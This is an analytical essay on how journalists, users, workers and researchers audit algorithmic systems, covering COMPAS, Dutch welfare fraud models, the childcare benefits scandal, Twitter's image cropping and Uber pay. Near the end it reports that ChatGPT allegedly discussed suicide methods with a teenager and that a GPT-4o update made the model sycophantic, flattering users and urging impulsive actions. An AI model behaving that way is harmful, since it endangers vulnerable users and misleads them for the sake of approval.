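In 2016 ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that the American company Northpointe made to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county used the scores to decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

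The sheriff's office gave the journalists the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists then checked who had a new arrest within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They treated any score above 4, which Northpointe labelled "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

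| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk among those *not* arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk among those who *were* arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share arrested again among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

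ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have been labelled low risk. After allowing for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score.

Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had already used this simple method in 2006 on a different risk score, comparing its errors by race in the records of 532 men on a work-release programme. He found that the score wrongly put 42.7% of the Black men in the high-risk group, against 27.7% of the white men, and he urged prisons to run the same check on their own scores.

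ProPublica could show the pattern of errors but not what produced it. Northpointe, which calculated the scores from 137 questions, gave ProPublica the basics of its formula shortly before publication but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding holds. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates and the error rates that depend on them are wrong, and these records can't be used to correct them.

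### Northpointe's reply and the proof

Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table supports this, showing that about 60% of defendants labeled higher-risk in each group were arrested again. ProPublica had published those figures too. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that software like COMPAS could not have met both standards. Her argument rests on a formula that anyone can derive by counting. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The software catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who go on to be arrested, so correct warnings make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the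 wrong warnings by the share of the group with no new arrest, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups 60% of warnings are correct and the software misses a third of the people who reoffend. With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, the formula gives false positive rates of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. As long as the other two rates are the same in both groups and the software catches at least some reoffenders, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal or every warning is correct. Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates with a stricter cut-off for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which critics had called too low.

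Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set out three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
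- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A set of scores can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This holds whether a computer or a person assigns the scores, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates would not remove this limit.

The proof does not settle which standard to give up, and that choice depends partly on how a label affects people. Chouldechova considered a simple case in which everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If the maximum were ten months longer, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who were not going to reoffend served about two months more, on average, than white defendants who were not going to reoffend, even if the label had equal predictive value for both groups.

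### What Rotterdam's model penalised

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients each year and investigated the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. According to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, the city investigated thousands of people with high scores, and hundreds lost their benefits.

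Rotterdam released its source code and technical documents fairly early but held back the model file for a year, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters answered that people can't easily change their age, the factor that most influenced the scores. Days after an appeal hearing in September 2022, the city agreed to hand over the file. Rotterdam also released the training data by accident when it sent the reporters summary charts whose code contained the individual records.

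With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change one characteristic and keep everything else the same. Only Meta could run a test like that on Facebook's job advertisements. The reporters made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared the scores. The same people were 1.25 times as likely to cross the threshold for investigation when listed as women as when listed as men, and 2.22 times as likely with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the threshold as a single Dutch man.

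The results for parents show why it matters to change only one characteristic. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the over-representation was only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other characteristics more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

The training data was also poor. It included only 52 people under 27, although the model relied on age more than on anything else. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

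Lighthouse Reports could not calculate the kind of error rates ProPublica had calculated, because Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the data had committed fraud. The newsroom could show that being a woman raised a person's score, but not that the city wrongly investigated women more often than men. A high score for a group might reflect more fraud or more past investigations of that group. ProPublica, by contrast, knew what happened to defendants but could not run the software.

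Two years before the journalists published, Rotterdam already had good reason to suspect that its model was biased, though it is hard to establish how much the city knew. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had suspended the model in 2021 after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove, and that it had changed the inputs four times before then. Outside auditors backed by the government had also warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to an article from the investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, but staff may have tested for bias in some other way. The journalists added the size of each effect and a way for others to check it. France's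 benefits agency, CNAF, seems to have known less about its own model, since it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

### Amsterdam's model under four measures

Amsterdam gave journalists a model and data on the model's errors. The city was building Smart Check, which used 15 characteristics to pick out welfare applications for an investigator to examine. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them immediately. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals.

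Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
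| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse than Dutch applicants on three measures but better on the false discovery rate. The base rates, meaning the share of each group whose applications warranted investigation, help explain why. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation. Those whose applications did not warrant investigation were therefore 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, and a base rate of 60%.

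In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 warrant investigation and 530 don't. The model flags 346 of them, 209 correctly and 137 wrongly. In a group of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 597 warrant investigation and 403 don't, and the model flags 531, 354 correctly and 177 wrongly. The false discovery rate is lower for the non-Dutch because the 177 wrong flags are 33% of all their flags, compared with 40% for the Dutch. But only 403 non-Dutch applicants don't warrant investigation, and the model wrongly flags 44% of them, so their false positive rate is higher than the 26% for the Dutch.

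Chouldechova's formula separates the causes (1 − PPV is the false discovery rate):

- Dutch: 0.47/0.53 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 ≈ 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 0.60/0.40 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 ≈ 0.44

The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is 1.7 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The difference in base rates alone would produce a ratio of about 1.67. The model also caught a larger share of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation (59%, against 44% of the Dutch ones), which multiplies the ratio by another 1.33. The lower false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants reduces the ratio by about a quarter.

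These base rates don't measure how often each group breaks the rules. The city trained the model on past investigations, in which more than half of the cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to apply it to non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference came from the investigators' judgments.

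Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. With these base rates, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still face a greater risk of being flagged than a Dutch one. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the false positive rate would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

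### What the theorem does not rule out

The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not warranted investigation. Afterwards, the two groups had nearly equal false positive shares, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially.

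Lighthouse Reports called this outcome mathematically guaranteed and wrote that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This goes further than the theorem. Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that the gaps can't all be zero when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not that reducing one gap always widens another.

As a counterexample, suppose a better model made half as many errors of each kind in each of Amsterdam's groups. Its flag rates would be 41% and 56%, its false discovery rates 17% and 16%, and its false positive rates 13% and 22%. All three gaps would shrink, with the base rates unchanged.

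*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how a model's accuracy limits attempts to make it fairer. When scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups equals the model's mean squared error (its average squared mistake) multiplied by a number that reflects how unevenly the outcome is spread between the groups. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while a fix that improves accuracy shrinks the total. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that every gap is small. Smart Check's scores were probably not calibrated in this way, because its training data was so different from the real population, so the identity is only a rough guide to what happened in Amsterdam.

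Small gaps between groups may also be good enough. In experiments on five real datasets, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value at once, even when base rates differ moderately. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be satisfactory, depending on the use, though people disadvantaged by a 10-point gap might disagree. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that such compromises have a limit, because the more base rates differ, the less fair a model must be to keep the same predictive power.

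### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did and to be right more often. Instead it flagged more, and was about as good as they were at finding applications worth investigating.

The bias also came back in the opposite direction. The first version had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the city set the threshold too low, which would have been easy to fix, but it found the reversal harder to explain.

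Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a 22% relative difference would be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The project team had wanted about another year to refine the model, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias".

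The accounts on the city's own websites differ from the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot had positive results on the chosen measures, and the project ended because of the city council's concerns. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, the city still says that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does, as tests before the pilot had suggested. The journalists' account is more convincing because it is based on figures from the pilot itself and fits what Groot Wassink said at the time.

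### Who understood what, and when

The people Smart Check would have evaluated were the first to object. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, was still recent.

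The council pointed out inputs that could lead to discrimination, and in response the city cut the number of inputs and removed age. But in March 2022, two months before the city's first bias test, the council called for the experiment to end. It argued that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

That is good evidence that affected people hold knowledge others lack, but weaker evidence that they understand a harm best. The council expected discrimination but could not have known which groups the model would wrongly flag, let alone that the pattern would reverse. But its main objection, that the city should not score applicants at all, did not depend on those details and would have applied to a more accurate model too.

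The city's own analysts found the bias against migrants and men in May 2022, before any journalist had asked about the system. They also tested the human caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace, which developers rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the existing system discriminated, and said the council had always maintained it did. After the pilot, the city went back to that system. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision, and that the old process had its own biases.

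Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023 and warned that reweighting might balance the results for migrants overall while leaving migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. The journalists later found that reweighting had indeed made the model less fair to another group, applicants with children, whom it was already more likely to wrongly flag. The city acknowledged that it had never checked for this bias.

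In this case, the developer was the first to find the largest bias and stopped the system without outside proof. The journalists confirmed the developer's figures, found one harm it had missed and published a fuller record than the city did. None of them has established why the bias reversed.

### Which systems journalists get to examine

The Pulitzer Center account describes an unusually open city. Lighthouse Reports believes Amsterdam cooperated because it was confident that it had built a fair system. Openness also made Rotterdam the centre of the earlier investigation, for which Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 records requests. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to release so much, and Lighthouse Reports (2023) explains that it did not choose the city for having an especially novel system. An agency that refuses every request may have a worse model and attract less criticism.

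Reporters also look for harm because they are looking for stories. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that earlier reporting, including its own, had covered the worst uses of this technology. A series of investigations that all find bias is therefore weak evidence of how common bias is in systems nobody investigated.

Amnesty International's study of Denmark's welfare agency shows what an investigation can establish without full access to the code. *How We Did It*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes Amnesty's two years of work, which included 34 interviews, two focus groups and many records requests. The agency released redacted documents but refused to share its full code and data or take part in a joint audit. The documents showed that the agency used one model to detect "atypical" living arrangements and another to score people's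 ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that these inputs would single out migrants and others whose households differ from the Danish norm. It could not measure whether they did, because the agency said that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and routinely overwrote its records of high-risk cases. If so, the agency could not have checked properly either. The interviews gave stronger evidence of how it felt to be investigated, which one person compared to having a gun pointed at them. The Danish authorities disputed parts of the findings.

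Amsterdam's figures have a different weakness because the city calculated them itself. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's published figures by more than rounding could explain.

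Getting individual records does not always solve the problem. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health insurance coverage. They found that an auditor's estimates of the differences between groups can become unreliable when an organisation strips down or anonymises individual records before sharing them. Totals calculated honestly from the full records avoid this, but they cover only the comparisons the auditor requested. Amsterdam's tables cover eight characteristics, including gender and citizenship, but only one at a time, so they can't show whether Smart Check treated migrant women worse than everyone else, as de Zwart had warned it might.

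## Reports from users, workers and families

People who tip off journalists about a system usually know only their own case. They have to compare it with other people's to find out whether it is part of a pattern, and thousands of strangers can do that within days on social media.

### How users share out the work

A user-driven audit typically begins when one person posts something odd. Others repeat the test or describe similar experiences, and they argue about the cause. If the posts attract enough attention, the company or a regulator responds. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases:

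- **Image cropping (2020):** users found that Twitter's software seemed to cut Black people out of picture previews.
- **ImageNet Roulette (2019):** an art project labelled people's photographs, often offensively, to expose bias in a well-known set of training images.
- **Portrait AI (from 2020):** an app that redrew selfies as old European paintings made people of colour look white.
- **Apple Card (2019):** users said that a new credit card gave men much higher limits than their wives.

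In every case, the median participant posted one tweet. The image-cropping case drew 11,323 tweets from 10,160 people, about 94% of whom posted only once. The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate.

| What the tweet did | Image cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
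|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread news or information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The "evidence" row is generous, because many Portrait AI users simply shared their portraits without meaning to test anything.

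Li and colleagues conclude that spreading the word and expressing outrage seem especially important for getting a response. The image cropping, ImageNet Roulette and Apple Card cases all attracted press coverage and led to a change or an official investigation. Portrait AI attracted few articles and no celebrities, and its developer only added an apology to the app's description. These cases suggest that publicity helps, but the researchers chose cases that were already prominent, so they can't show how often users complain without result. Portrait AI also seems to have had a single developer, who may have been less able to fix the problem.

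The users whose Apple Card tweets drew the most attention typically had far more followers than other participants. The median was about 123,000 followers for the ten accounts whose tweets got the most likes and retweets, compared with about 130 for the other participants.

The Apple Card case began on 7 November 2019, when the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience, and within two days New York's financial regulator had announced an investigation. About a year and a half later, it found no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the card's release. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan objected that the regulator's method fell well short of a modern audit. The tweets could not establish whether the card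 discriminated against women, because couples with equal limits had little reason to post and only the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had everyone's applications.

### Twitter's image crop

Users could test the image-cropping software much more easily, since anyone could upload a picture and look at the preview. On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that the preview of a picture of himself and a Black colleague always showed Madland, even when he flipped the picture. He had been posting about Zoom's failure to recognise his colleague's face.

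Two days later another user posted what they called a "horrible experiment", according to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020). In the best-known version of the test, users put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall image, so that the preview could fit only one of them. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Other users proposed rival explanations, such as contrast, glasses or a smile. One suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to see whether the result changed.

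Twitter replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). The software scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explained that before release the company had joined pairs of faces into one image and recorded which face contained that point. It had run 200 trials for each pair of groups.

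Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the measurement for the company with 10,000 random pairings of celebrity photographs for each comparison. Without bias, each group would win half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that standard, which work out as follows:

| Comparison | Group the crop favoured | How often |
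|---|---|---|
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| Women and men | Women | 58% |

The developer's first test probably missed the bias because it was too small. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 54% would be hard to tell from 50%. The users had noticed a real bias, but their most famous example made it look far stronger than it was, because McConnell won every time while white people in general won 54% of the time. One user recognised that single examples prove little and ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. That test favoured Black faces, but its margin of error was about 10 points.

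The background of the photographs may explain the contradiction. The 92-trial test used plain white backgrounds, whereas most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones, against which lighter skin stands out. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. They call the contrast explanation speculative and say that it would not excuse the disparity. At least one Twitter user had already proposed contrast as the cause in 2020, but testing the idea properly required the model's scores.

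Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's chests or legs. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that the software centred about three in each group on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. A general tendency is therefore unlikely, but the users may still have been right, because a fault that affected one picture in 100 could easily be absent from a sample that small.

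In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full on its phone apps, with an accurate preview before posting. Twitter had concluded that people should decide how to crop their images, so it did this instead of trying to make its cropping model more balanced. Users had objected to having no say in how their pictures appeared, and even a perfectly balanced model would have made that choice for them.

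Some companies now ask users for reports of this kind. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had tried it. The practitioners wanted to find their teams' blind spots and to gather evidence that would persuade their employers to work on fairness. They had trouble recruiting people with relevant experience and guiding them without passing on those blind spots. They also worried that a majority vote among users would hide the biases they were looking for. Publicity risks, privacy rules and the pursuit of profit also hindered this work, so a user's report could fail to change anything even if it convinced the employee who read it.

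### The Dutch parents

Twitter users who reported that its software cropped people out of pictures got an official explanation in two weeks. Dutch parents whom the tax office wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud suffered far more serious losses but waited years for one.

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years the tax office took an "all or nothing" approach, so a parent who had made a small error could have to repay a whole year's allowance. If officials labelled a parent as having acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a repayment plan based on income and could seize the family's car or force the sale of its home. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that officials applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of the labels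 were unjustified by present-day standards.

Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often met with silence, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports. Some had written to a minister by December 2013. The best-documented case, known as CAF 11, concerned about 300 families whose allowances the tax office had stopped as a group. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the case, which then went as follows:

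- **March 2016:** Having got nowhere with the tax office, González Pérez went back to the National Ombudsman, who again referred her to the tax office's complaints department.
- **November 2016:** The Ombudsman opened an investigation.
- **March 2017:** The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled against the tax office in one of the families' cases. A tax office adviser named Palmen wrote to her managers that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice.
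- **August 2017:** The Ombudsman published a report that recommended compensation. The next state secretary responsible for the tax office treated the case as an isolated one.
- **June 2019:** After questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, he accepted that the case against the parents was too weak.
- **December 2019:** The finance minister told parliament that 280 of 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation.

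González Pérez also approached Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament. Omtzigt and the Socialist Renske Leijten became two of the families' most prominent political supporters, according to Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020).

The inquiry's hearings show how officials could discredit the parents' accounts. Eric Wiebes, state secretary from 2014 to 2017, had begun to doubt the tax office's treatment of parents at another childcare organisation after hearing from members of parliament and others. He called a meeting with the officials handling the case and left it believing that the parents were "thoroughly malicious". The courts made things worse because the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a parent who appealed would often lose.

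### What part the risk model played

A parent could tell that the accusation was false, but people who dealt with many families were better placed to notice that the tax office treated foreign families differently. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their allowance and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records of parents with dual nationality. Both went to the data protection authority.

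The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received its first tip in April 2017, according to its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). That July the tax office told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. In April 2019 the head of its benefits department admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete.

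The tax office had used a risk model since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and compared new applications with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. It gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. They could not see why an application had scored high. A high score could delay payment and lead to a demand for documents.

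One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Records show that the model used it from at least March 2016 until October 2018, when the tax office removed it because it no longer helped with prediction. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tips were therefore right that nationality played a part. The records of dual nationality were a separate violation, because the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passport they held.

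After several dozen people complained to it, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights measured who was affected. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, published an account of the study, which covered everyone who received the allowance in 2014 or 2018. In 2014 the odds that the model would select a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for a person of Dutch descent. For the group fraud actions, of which CAF 11 was one, the ratio was 16.10. These ratios are not adjusted for other differences between the families, so they don't show how much of the gap the nationality indicator caused. The Institute considered them enough to presume discrimination, as it did with the tests of Facebook's job advertisements.

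The model was not the main cause of the scandal. The group actions, which began with suspicions about childcare organisations, showed a larger disparity than the model's selections. A high score led to a check, but the law and the officials applying it turned a small error into a ruinous debt. The 2020 inquiry, after which the government resigned, did not examine the risk profiles. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that using data against fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. But it also blamed badly designed laws, budget cuts and courts that failed to protect people. It added that members of parliament and journalists had helped to drive the tough policy, so the press had contributed to the harm that reporters later exposed.

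The number of victims is still uncertain. Ministers at first thought only a few hundred families were affected, which was far too low. Later counts may be too high, because people could receive compensation by coming forward. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

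### Drivers who pooled their pay records

Workers managed by an algorithm have an advantage over the Dutch parents, because each job leaves a record of what it paid. Uber drivers in Britain used their legal right to their own data to request these records from the company. Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with the drivers and trade union organisers to combine the records, and published the results in 2025.

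The study covered 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. An algorithm began to vary fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip, so drivers no longer received a fixed share of the fare. Drivers suspected they were losing out, but a few bad weeks could have been chance. The pooled records showed that pay had fallen, that Uber's typical share of the fare had risen from about 25% to 29%, and that drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Pay had also become less predictable and more unequal. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

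The data from the 258 Uber drivers is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints, because it came from Uber's own records and covered good weeks as well as bad. But the drivers were volunteers and may not have been typical. Comparing the periods before and after the new pricing also can't separate its effects from those of other changes at the time, such as more drivers competing for work. The drivers couldn't see how the algorithm set a price, either.

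### Families and chatbots

Conversations with a chatbot leave a record too, but usually only the user and the company can read it. In several of the cases that became public in 2025, relatives did not learn what had been said until after a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In a November court filing, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had bypassed its safeguards and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

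Some users recovered and reported their own cases. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He began to doubt this after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He gave the full transcript to *The New York Times* and became active in the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences and their families. In November 2025 he was among the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI, four of which concerned suicides. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

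Complete transcripts are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but OpenAI has complained that the Raines' lawsuit quotes Adam's conversations selectively. Even a complete transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since people already in crisis may turn to one for help. In a case report, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescription stimulants and had hardly slept, so the psychiatrists could not say how much the chatbot had contributed.

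Lawsuits may not establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's harm. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Megan Garcia's. She had alleged that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the agreement meant that no jury would decide whether it had. Cases also reach court or a newspaper only if someone finds the messages and is willing to make them public, so they can't show how common such conversations are.

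### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 ChatGPT users noticed a fault that OpenAI had let through despite having access to the model, the test results and expert testers. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

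The update generally did well on automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

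After the release, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd or dangerous ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Users had identified the fault within days, but they could not tell from their screenshots what had caused it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback had therefore probably helped to create the fault as well as expose it. Users could see that ChatGPT was flattering many of them when they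 compared screenshots, a pattern that was not visible in a thumbs-up for a single reply.

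## What only company data and inside access can show

In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published some estimates of how common dangerous conversations with ChatGPT were. Families' lawsuits could not show this, but OpenAI could search all of its users' conversations.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show certain warning signs in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025) pointed out that even tiny percentages of them meant a lot of people.

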